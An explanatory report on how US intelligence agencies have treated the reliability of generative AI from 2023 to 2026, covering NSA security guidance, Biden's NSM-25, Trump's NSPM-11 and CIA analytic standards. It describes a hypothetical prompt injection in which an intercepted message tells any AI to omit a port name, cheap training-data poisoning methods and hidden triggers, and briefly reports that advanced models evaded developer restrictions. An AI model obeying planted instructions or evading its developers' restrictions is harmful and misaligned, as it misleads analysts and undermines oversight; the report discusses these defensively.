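# US intelligence agencies on the reliability of generative AI: statements and policy, 2023 to 2026

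## The agencies, their rules and what "reliable" means

The United States intelligence community consists of 18 government organisations, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). They collect information about foreign powers and other threats and explain it to the president, Congress and military commanders. Since 2023 their leaders have spoken in public about how far they trust generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, which write by predicting what comes next in a text. President Joe Biden set rules for AI in national security in October 2024 in a memorandum called NSM-25. President Donald Trump replaced it in June 2026 with his own rules, in a memorandum called NSPM-11.

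These statements express four positions. The NSA prioritizes system security. Biden's rules limited AI use according to risk. The Trump administration wants fast adoption, with testing inside government. The CIA lets AI write drafts but keeps a human analyst responsible for the result. The positions overlap a good deal, and some of the apparent disagreement arises because officials use "reliable" to mean several different things.

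### Who speaks, and what binds

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the 18 organisations, and the director's office, ODNI, writes rules that all of them must follow. Jay Clayton, the current DNI, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so he now has a hand in both layers of rules.

The CIA recruits human sources abroad and writes analysis from every kind of intelligence. Its directors speak only for the CIA. The NSA intercepts communications and helps protect national security systems, the government information systems used for intelligence, military and similarly sensitive work. In September 2023 the NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, announced the AI Security Center, a unit for securing AI, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence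 Security Center*. By October 2026 the NSA (2026) was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center. This is a change in wording, and the center's work is not limited to AI that is more intelligent than people.

These offices' statements and documents differ greatly in legal force. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe promised in June 2026 that his agency would take "smart risks" with AI. His promise is a fair guide to what the leadership wants, but remarks are not binding, and a CIA officer who ignored this one would break no rule. The NSA's published guidance on AI, including an April 2024 document on secure deployment, is advice that organisations can choose whether to follow, though a contract or a later policy can make it mandatory.

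A presidential memorandum is an order to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention executive orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders* that lawyers accept the power as inherent in the office. According to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, whatever its heading, and stays in force under a new president until that president acts. Biden's memorandum therefore remained in force for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term. The closing provisions of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) make that memorandum subject to existing law and give no outside party a right to enforce it in court, so a person harmed because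 an agency skipped its tests could not sue under it.

A statute binds both the agencies and the president, and only Congress can repeal it. The main one here is the U.S. Code's section *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*. It requires the DNI to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including when to monitor, retrain or retire them and how to hold outside suppliers to performance targets. In December 2025 Congress added a duty to set testing standards in proportion to risk. Congress listed machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples of common uses. The list is open-ended, but it does not include summarising or drafting, the work for which analysts most obviously want a language model. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the intelligence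 committee reported in May 2026, proposes sections on AI policy and analytic standards, but it is still a bill and has no force until it passes.

The DNI's directives rank below the president's orders and bind every organisation in the intelligence community. The one on AI is Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its present standing is somewhat unclear. Avril Haines, then the DNI, signed it three days before Biden left office and based its risk rules on NSM-25. Trump's memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without specifying which guidance, and ordered agency heads to bring their policies into line. The parts of Directive 505 that only carry out NSM-25 probably no longer have a basis. But the directive also cites the statute as its authority, and a change of memorandum does not remove the DNI's statutory duties.

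### Why agencies want the models, and why the setting is hard

Agencies are turning to generative AI because they collect far more data than their staff can read, and officials fear that data from a growing number of sensors will overwhelm them, as Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. Bajak's main example is Sable Spear, a 2019 operation in which a contractor searched unclassified data for Chinese traffickers of the opioid fentanyl. The software found twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone, and generative AI then wrote summaries of the evidence. Bajak gave no rate of false leads, so these figures are better evidence of how much the software can find than of how accurate it is.

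Unlike most office work, intelligence analysis involves some material that exists to mislead. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer whom Bajak quoted, compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing your pieces and slipping in pieces from another box. Brown was writing about the much weaker models of 2024, but this objection would also apply to better ones because it concerns the evidence.

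Secrecy adds a second difficulty. An agency can run a model on secret material only on a network that it has approved for that material, so analysts cannot use a new commercial model for classified work as soon as it is released. Models can also leak information. John Beieler, the AI lead at ODNI, told Bajak that nobody can delete a single piece of information from a language model and guarantee that it is gone. Under Directive 505, if a model could reveal or recreate the classified data it has processed, its output takes the highest classification of all that data, so even a summary of a newspaper article could be marked top secret. An agency can use another marking if existing guidance justifies it.

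*AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and to make sense of it. A president who was not in the room when a foreign government made a decision has no independent way to notice that a report about it is wrong, so most of the checking has to happen before the report leaves the agency. Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director for analysis, told Bajak that she doubted any president would accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation.

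### Four questions inside one word

A hypothetical example helps separate the meanings of "reliable". In this example, a model reads twenty intercepted messages between a shipping agent and a buyer of machine parts and writes a one-paragraph summary for an analyst.

"Reliable" can mean that the output is true. Suppose a model's summary of twenty intercepted messages gives March 14 as the delivery date, but none of the messages contains a date. This is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. It happens because the model generates probable text, and a sentence about a delivery is likely to include a date. A summary can also match its sources and still be false. If all twenty messages give March 14, but the two correspondents suspect a wiretap and are lying, a better summariser would not help, because the fault lies in the source and somebody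 has to judge the source.

Reliability includes whether quality holds on unfamiliar input. The agency tested the model on ordinary business correspondence, but six of these messages are in a regional dialect and call the shipment "the wedding". The summary mistakenly describes a family party.

One meaning of "reliable" is that an adversary cannot tamper with the system. Suppose the buyer guesses that a machine reads the traffic and adds to the eleventh message an instruction for any AI to leave out the name of the port. If the model obeys, the summary omits the port, though every other sentence in it is correct. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A model with this weakness could still pass a test on clean messages.

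"Reliable" can also mean that the system is available when needed. If the supplier has suspended the agency's account or the classified network is down on the night of March 13, there is no summary. Nobody can overlook this failure, unlike the others.

The remedies have little in common. Comparing the summary with the messages exposes the invented date, and testing on a wider range of language would have exposed the wedding error. Filters and access controls make the planted instruction less likely to work. A second supplier helps if the first cuts the agency off. A system can still invent dates even if it never goes down and no outsider has tampered with it.

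NSPM-11 defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Whether the model that invented the date was reliable therefore depends on what the agency required. It was reliable if the agency required a readable summary within a minute, but not if every claim had to have a message behind it. None of the memorandum's definitions includes truth, so a model's output has to be true for the model to count as reliable only if someone writes that into the requirement.

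Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. The dialect messages fit this definition closely. Tampering and outages fall under AI security, the protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The memorandum also raises the specific risk that a supplier or an adversary might switch off a system the government depends on.

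The two remaining terms describe people's ability to direct and correct a system. Steerability is the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. For example, engineers could train the summariser to report "no date given" instead of inventing one. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action, here by catching the invented date and withdrawing the summary.

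Controllability therefore depends on somebody noticing errors, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. An analyst who has compared fifty summaries with the original messages and found no mistakes may well not check the next one. Better models could make this worse, since rarer errors give people less reason to check.

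### The standard for analysis

The agencies already had a measure of good analysis that they could apply to AI. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required the DNI's office to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, meaning analysis that an agency has evaluated, written up and sent to decision-makers. The office set its standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and June 2023, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains these standards and applies to every agency in the community. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine rules of craft.

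Three of those rules apply directly to the twenty messages. A product must describe the quality and credibility of its sources, including possible deception, so a report on the delivery should mention any sign that the correspondents suspected a wiretap. It must distinguish evidence from the analyst's assumptions and judgments. It must also consider plausible alternatives, including the possibility that the messages refer to an actual wedding.

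A fourth rule governs uncertainty. Analysts who express a likelihood must take their words from a fixed scale:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
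| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood because it concerns the basis for the judgment, and Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We judge with high confidence that delivery is likely" breaks the rule. A language model can easily learn to use this vocabulary, but an agency would have to track outcomes to find out whether the events the model calls "likely" happen 55 to 80 percent of the time. The directive requires each agency to review its products against the standards, and agencies could use these reviews to compare AI-assisted work with other work. ODNI prepares the findings of its own community-wide reviews for Congress and the agencies, but the directive does not call for publishing them.

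The 2015 text of Directive 203, including its 2022 amendments, does not mention AI. In the annual defence act, Congress required the DNI to report whether the directive and its companion on sourcing, Directive 206, gave analysts enough guidance on using and disclosing AI (*FY2024 NDAA, Section 7510*, reproduced by the legal archive ETO AGORA). The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, called for an update clarifying who owns the analysis.

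Under Directive 505, issued five months later, intelligence personnel remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its output. Recipients should be told, for instance through a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive, unless security prevents it. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that analysts can still meet Directives 203 and 206. The directive sets no maximum error rate for models and leaves the burden with the person who signs the product.

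### Documents and statements, 2023 to 2026

- **September 2023:** Nakasone announces the NSA's AI Security Center.
- **December 22, 2023:** Congress requires minimum guidelines for evaluating AI models and a briefing on Directives 203 and 206.
- **April 2024:** The NSA and partner agencies publish guidance on deploying AI systems securely.
- **October 24, 2024:** Biden issues NSM-25, together with a framework that lists prohibited and high-impact uses of AI.
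- **November 2024:** ODNI discloses interim guidance on large general-purpose models, as DataGuidance reported in *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*.
- **December 2, 2024:** ODNI sets rules for citing public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, Federal News Network reported.
- **January 17, 2025:** Haines signs Directive 505 on AI.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
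- **December 18, 2025:** Congress adds the duty to set testing standards in proportion to risk.
- **April 2026:** CIA deputy director Michael Ellis speaks about AI and cyber intelligence, in remarks that Defense One (2026) reported.
- **May 20, 2026:** The NSA publishes security guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.
- **June 5, 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11 and rescinds NSM-25.
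- **June 30, 2026:** Press reports carry Ratcliffe's "smart risks" remark.
- **October 20, 2026:** The NSA and other agencies publish guidance on preparing for and managing AI incidents.

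## The NSA's position: secure the system first

The NSA first treated generative AI as a security problem. General Nakasone announced the agency's AI Security Center on September 28, 2023. An NSA study had already identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Nakasone put the center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private companies and foreign partners, and wanted it to become the agency's focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. He said "AI helps us, but our decisions are made by humans" when asked that day about automating analysis.

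The center's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines its subject as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Corrupted training data can teach a model the wrong thing, a planted instruction can make it do the wrong thing, and a cleverly worded question can get it to reveal a secret. The rest of the definition is narrower and refers to "digital attacks, thefts, and damage", although in ordinary English "doing the wrong thing" would also cover inventing a delivery date.

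The center took its current name in October 2026, when other parts of the government were also starting to call AI "super intelligence". The NSA (2026) still used the old name on a page dated October 1. A reorganisation may matter more than the new name. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, was replacing the agency's directorates with five mission centers, including one for AI, and that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear.

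### The April 2024 guidance

The center's first publication was *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024), released on April 15, 2024. The NSA wrote it with the FBI, the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The NSA meant it mainly for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems.

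The agencies treat models as software that can have the same weaknesses as any other software, so much of their advice is ordinary cybersecurity applied to model files. The first part of the advice covers the environment in which the model will run, the second covers protecting the model itself, and the third covers daily operation and maintenance.

In the earlier example of a model that summarised twenty intercepted messages, the agency might get the model from an outside developer and plan to run it on its own network. Before the file arrives, the agency would make the person accountable for its cybersecurity accountable for the system's security too. It would require the developer to provide a threat model, which describes how somebody might attack the system. Its engineers would set up protections between the model and the rest of the network, assuming that an intruder may already be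 inside.

When the model file arrives, engineers open it in an isolated zone rather than on the working network. They scan it for malicious code, since some model files can run hidden commands when loaded. They also compute a checksum, a short string derived from the whole file. Any change to the file changes the checksum, so if it matches the developer's value, the agency has the file the developer released.

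A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its output. The agencies recommend encrypting them, storing them in a separate enclave and requiring two people to act together to access them. Somebody who stole the weights could study the model at leisure and look for messages that mislead it.

Once analysts start using the model, a filter screens incoming text for suspicious content, such as an instruction hidden in a message. The system logs inputs, outputs and errors, and alerts staff to unusual patterns. The agency repeats its full evaluation before using an updated version. It also keeps a protected copy of each release so it can return to the last good one if an update goes wrong.

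These steps work very differently against three kinds of failure. In the first, an intruder replaces the model on the agency's server. In the second, an adversary corrupts the training data before the developer releases the model, so that the model omits a certain port whenever a certain company appears. In the third, the model invents a delivery date of March 14 without anyone having tampered with it.

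| Step | Replaced file | Corrupted training data | Invented date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection in isolation | No, the swap comes later | Only if a test happens to name the company | Only if testers compare summaries with sources |
| Checksum | Yes, at the next check | No | No |
| Locked weights | Makes the swap harder | No | No |
| Input filter | No | Unlikely | No |
| Output logs | Perhaps | Perhaps, after the fact | Records the date without flagging it |
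| Evaluation after an update | Perhaps | Perhaps | If it includes accuracy on dates |
| Return to an earlier version | Yes | Only if that version is clean | Unlikely to help |

Most of the steps detect or prevent interference, but interference did not cause the invented date. The file is authentic, the messages are clean, and the false sentence looks like the true ones around it in the log. An earlier version of the model would probably make similar mistakes. Finding the error requires someone to compare the summary with the messages, and the agencies do not assign that job to anyone. The "human-in-the-loop" they recommend is for releasing new versions and for automated security work.

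The guidance asks for accuracy tests after any modification of the model and again before an updated version goes into service, with results "within acceptable limits". The agencies set no number, so an organisation could tolerate one invented date in ten summaries, or one in ten thousand, and still follow the guidance. A single limit would be unlikely to suit both a malware detector and a summariser, but without one, whoever deploys the model decides how much error to accept, which is the decision that matters most to an analyst.

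The text also excludes organisations that use AI systems run by others. When analysts query a commercial supplier's service, the supplier holds the model's weights, so the agency cannot inspect them, compute their checksum or restore last month's version. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026) partly fills this gap by including third-party services among the parts of an AI supply chain that need attention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists the NSA among the agencies that put their names to that guidance.

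### Whether security testing shows reliability

The argument for putting security first is that tampering can defeat any accuracy test. Suppose testers find that a model gets 98 percent of dates right. If an intruder replaces the model that night, the 98 percent figure no longer applies to the model the agency is using. A hidden trigger is worse, because a model that misbehaves only when one company's name appears can keep scoring 98 percent on the test for years.

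Planting such faults can be cheap. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the center wrote with CISA, the FBI and three allied countries' agencies, describes two methods. Some training collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have expired. Anyone who buys the domains can change what a model will learn from them. The agencies say that buying enough domains for an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for a collection called COYO-700M. The other method exploits Wikipedia's twice-monthly snapshots, which developers download for training. An attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot can get false text into the copy before volunteers correct it. The agencies cite an industry analysis that estimated up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia could be altered this way.

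Checksums stop the first method if the list's compiler recorded one for every item and developers verify them. Text gathered from the open web often has no trusted original to compare against. The agencies suggest relying on claims that many sites repeat, and ask buyers to consider requiring the developer to certify that its model is free of data known to be compromised. They admit that filtering at this scale is a "best-effort endeavor".

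It is also hard to tell attacks from drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from the training data. The agencies advise that a slow decline is more likely to indicate drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to indicate an attack. This seems a sensible first guess, but a patient intelligence service could corrupt data slowly enough to look like drift.

All of this supports the claim that a model must be secure to be reliable, but security is not enough, because a language model trained only on accurate text can still hallucinate. The agencies write that data security helps ensure accuracy. That is true for errors caused by bad data, but invented dates often have another cause.

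Data security cannot establish whether an intercepted message is true. The agencies recommend tracking provenance, meaning where data came from and who has changed it, but they also quote a warning that provenance metadata alone cannot settle whether content is "true". The NSA may be able to prove which line carried a message and that nobody altered it afterwards, but the message could still be a lie.

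Passing a security test is therefore good evidence that the model in use is the one somebody evaluated, and that outsiders have not changed its behaviour since. The usefulness of this evidence depends on what that evaluation measured. If nobody measured how often the model invents dates, the agency will not know that error rate, however secure the model is.

### What the NSA published next

In April 2024 the NSA said it planned guidance on several more topics, including data security, incident response, and model testing and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The data security guidance came out in May 2025. In December 2025 the NSA joined CISA and Australia's cyber agency in publishing principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

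The 2026 publications deal increasingly with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. On April 30 the NSA (2026) joined in releasing an Australian-led guide to adopting them. The guide recommends introducing agents in stages, with monitoring and human oversight, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*. In May the center published its own sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026), on the connections between models and other software. Such connections make errors more serious, because an agent that follows a planted instruction might send a file, while a summariser would just write a bad paragraph. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on preparing for and handling incidents that arise while organisations test AI models.

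None of these titles deals with measuring whether a model's answers are true, which is consistent with the center's job. An agency that wants to know what rate of hallucination is acceptable has to look elsewhere.

### A tester of other people's models

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA a new kind of testing to do. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

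Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that an earlier version had allowed 90 days, and that Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that only the access is voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label, which rests on a classified test that the developer may be unable to see or contest.

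These tests measure how dangerous a model would be in a hacker's hands, so a high score is a reason for caution. A model could score high and still invent delivery dates. The score may have some indirect value, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is probably good at other technical work. But the order does not call for tests of whether a model's output is true. NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days later, covers testing for intelligence work.

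These tests also do not fully match the 2024 guidance. In August 2026 the White House told developers that the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. These models are the easiest for an agency to import and run itself, but it would have to examine them without the program's help.

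### A user with its own appetite for AI

The same article reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference that month, "We want access to all the models." He did not identify the companies involved or the models already in use. "Access" could mean using a supplier's service, testing a model's security or running a copy inside a government network. The 2024 guidance fits the last meaning best.

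Defense One also cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, although parts of the agency had temporarily lost access to it. The NSA was using it to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Errors in this work are easier to find than errors in a claim about what a foreign buyer intends, because an engineer can try to exploit a reported flaw on a test machine and learn whether it is real.

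Kosiba also promised human checking. He said the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" that the agency is complying with the law, meaning surveillance law and the NSA's internal rules. A summary can comply with both and still give the wrong date, so his promise is evidence of legal review but leaves open how the agency checks facts.

In September David Imbordino, who leads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said he hoped AI would let the agency "triage so much more" of what it collects and greatly speed up work that takes days or weeks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Mistakes in triage would be harder to notice than mistakes in summaries, because an analyst can check a summary against the original messages but may never learn that a message exists if the tool wrongly sets it aside. The NSA could estimate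 how often this happens by having people read a random sample of what the tool rejects, but Imbordino's reported remarks include no such figure.

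## From limits by risk to rapid adoption

The NSA's guidance lets whoever deploys a model decide what error rate is acceptable. In October 2024 the Biden administration narrowed that discretion by requiring agencies to check a system more thoroughly before using it where mistakes could do more harm. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is based on the need for speed. It requires testing but leaves most of the detail to later guidance.

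### Biden's rules

NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), also urged agencies to adopt AI. It warned that the United States risked losing ground to competitors if the government did not act with "responsible speed". It told the Defense Department and ODNI to form a working group to suggest ways to buy AI faster and help less experienced companies compete. Intelligence agencies were to review their policies with inaccurate outputs and "threats to analytic integrity" in mind.

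The White House put the detailed rules in a companion document, the 2024 Framework. It prohibited some uses of AI, required extra checks for "high-impact" ones, and only encouraged those checks for most of the rest. It also set additional safeguards for decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring.

Most of the prohibitions protected rights. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their right to free speech. Two dealt with reliability, and both were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if it had rigorously tested the system for that purpose and if trained staff oversaw the estimates. It could circulate analysis based solely on AI output only if it warned readers that the analysis had no other basis.

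The Framework classed a use as high-impact if AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen serious risks, for instance to national security, civil liberties or safety. Its examples included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence.

The model that summarises twenty intercepted messages could therefore fall under different rules depending on how the summary is used. If an analyst compares the summary with the messages and then writes a report, the use is probably not high-impact. If the agency sends the summary straight to policymakers as finished intelligence, the use is high-impact and the summary needs a warning. If a commander boards a ship mainly because of the summary, the use is probably high-impact too, even though a person made the decision. The classification depended on agencies describing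 the human role accurately, because when an analyst approves fifty summaries an hour, the checking is nominal and the model is close to being the sole author.

Agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin following minimum practices for high-impact uses. An agency that wanted a model to write finished reports alone would first have to record the purpose, the expected benefits and the ways the model could fail. It could go ahead only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It would also have to document whether the model's data covered the range of messages the model might process, and how the agency would measure and limit errors.

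The agency then had to test the model in a realistic context and, where practicable, have a reviewer who had not helped develop it evaluate it separately. It had to train operators in the model's limitations and expected failures, and have a process to reduce automation bias. After deployment, it had to keep monitoring the model and periodically review whether its risks had changed. The Framework set no maximum error rate, so each agency decided for itself how many errors, such as invented dates, were acceptable.

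An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system for up to a year, and renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing how the practice would increase risks, unacceptably impede critical operations or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to the department head and the White House within three days. The DNI and the defense secretary were to publish the number of waivers each year.

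### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, says slow adoption, especially in large organisations, is holding back AI's benefits. It calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It also recommends that the military and the intelligence agencies regularly compare how far the United States and its rivals have adopted AI in national security, and adjust their own programmes in response. Such comparisons could show that a rival had adopted AI faster, but an agency could rank first in adoption while using a tool that often produces false information.

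The plan calls for technical standards for data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states, because agencies are likely to run AI on some of their most sensitive data. It also calls for ODNI to publish an intelligence community standard on AI assurance under Directive 505, so the new administration was building on at least one of its predecessor's rules. The Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme also continued under the new president, and Breaking Defense noted that the plan endorsed further work on it. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, praised the plan's emphasis on making defence systems secure and reliable.

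The plan describes the inner workings of the most advanced models as "poorly understood" and says that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, so the plan says advanced AI is challenging to use "where lives are at stake". It calls for research, including a programme on interpreting and controlling models led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Such research may take years, but the plan calls for agencies to adopt models now.

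### NSPM-11

NSPM-11 has four policies, which it calls pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". "Adaptation" means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers where possible, and customising or building systems where security or the mission rules that out.

"Assurance" requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies to carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". Suppliers must not be able to switch off a system that the government depends on.

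The last pillar, "accountability", makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. These duties do not cover fabricated details, such as an invented delivery date in a summary.

The memorandum rescinded NSM-25 and with it the 2024 Framework. The White House justified this in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, saying that NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. The text of NSM-25 offers little support for the second charge, since it called for a competitive market and access to a wide range of systems, though agencies may still have ended up relying on one supplier in practice.

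This table compares the main rules on reliability.

| Rule in 2024 | What NSPM-11 did with it |
|---|---|
| Adopt AI with "responsible speed" | Kept the goal and called for the best models "without delay" |
| Test casualty-estimation systems and have trained staff oversee them | Dropped the specific rule; the general duty to test applies |
| Warn readers about analysis based solely on AI | Dropped it, though Directive 505 has a similar disclosure rule |
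| Apply extra checks to high-impact uses | Dropped the category; a new governance policy could restore it |
| Weigh benefits against risks before use | Dropped it; the same policy could restore it |
| Test in a realistic context | Kept a general duty to test and ordered common methods |
| Have somebody outside the development team evaluate the system | Included no counterpart |
| Train operators | Ordered a curriculum that covers AI's limitations |
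| Guard against automation bias | Did not mention it |
| Monitor systems in use | Kept it in part, since a "controllable" system is one that people can monitor |
| List high-impact uses and publish the number of waivers | Dropped both; the new policy must contain some reporting requirements |
| Hold people accountable for AI-based decisions | Kept it for commanders and agency heads |

### What still depends on new guidance

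Much of the right-hand column depends on documents that NSPM-11 ordered without specifying their contents. Four were due by September 3, 2026: a revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for computing facilities.

The governance policy matters most for intelligence analysis. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for those systems, were to write it. Edwards (2026) reported in June, in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, that Trump had re-established the committee in a separate policy. The governance policy must follow the civilian AI rules in budget office memorandum M-25-21 as closely as is appropriate. Those rules include a high-impact category, so something like Biden's sorting by risk could return.

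The weapons directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The new version had not come out by July 24, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions. It is unclear whether the new directive and the governance policy came out on time.

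Two more documents relevant to reliability were due to White House officials by October 3 for review before publication. One is a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical systems, so it may mainly concern security. The other is a set of standard testing methods from the NSA, the Pentagon and the DNI.

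The U.S. Congress has set testing duties that do not depend on either president's memorandum. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, part of the annual defence act, calls for testing in proportion to risk. It requires the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer, or another official chosen by the DNI, to set benchmarks and methods that cover performance, safety, lawfulness and several other qualities. The DNI must also apply the community's AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies run in classified environments, the same models that NSPM-11 tells agencies to adopt quickly.

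Section 6603 also requires standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before buying them. It does not require agencies to test every model before purchase, and it sets no deadline. But a presidential order to adopt models "without delay" cannot cancel these statutory duties.

### How big a change was it?

Observers disagreed about this, partly because they compared NSPM-11 with different things. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contained no framework to replace the old one. It also criticised a reference to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too. EPIC is right about the written procedures, because the prohibited list, the high-impact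 list and the minimum practices were all removed and the memorandum itself contains no substitute.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, viewed the memo more favorably in separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, who had worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, saw "more continuity than change". His main example was human accountability, which experts in both parties support. He was less confident that this White House would follow the memo, and thought Congress should keep watching.

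Horowitz's view and EPIC's are compatible. Both presidents wanted fast adoption and accountable humans, but only Biden's Framework specified what an agency had to do before deploying a high-impact system. Those procedures matter more than the shared principles to somebody checking a delivery date. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly argued that the memorandum makes clear commitments on civil liberties but creates no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce them.

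Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the memorandum as a move towards caution because it required rigorous testing, whereas Trump's earlier directives had promised to dismantle regulation. He attributed the shift partly to evidence that advanced models had evaded restrictions set by their developers. The memorandum does demand more testing than Trump's first orders did, but the Action Plan had already asked for an assurance standard, and the added testing does not make the memorandum stricter than the 2024 rules.

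### Who can switch a model off

The ban on suppliers disabling systems has no close equivalent in the 2024 Framework. It followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the military not use its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which, according to Klare, essentially barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, Defense One reported in August. Klare wrote in September that the case was still in court.

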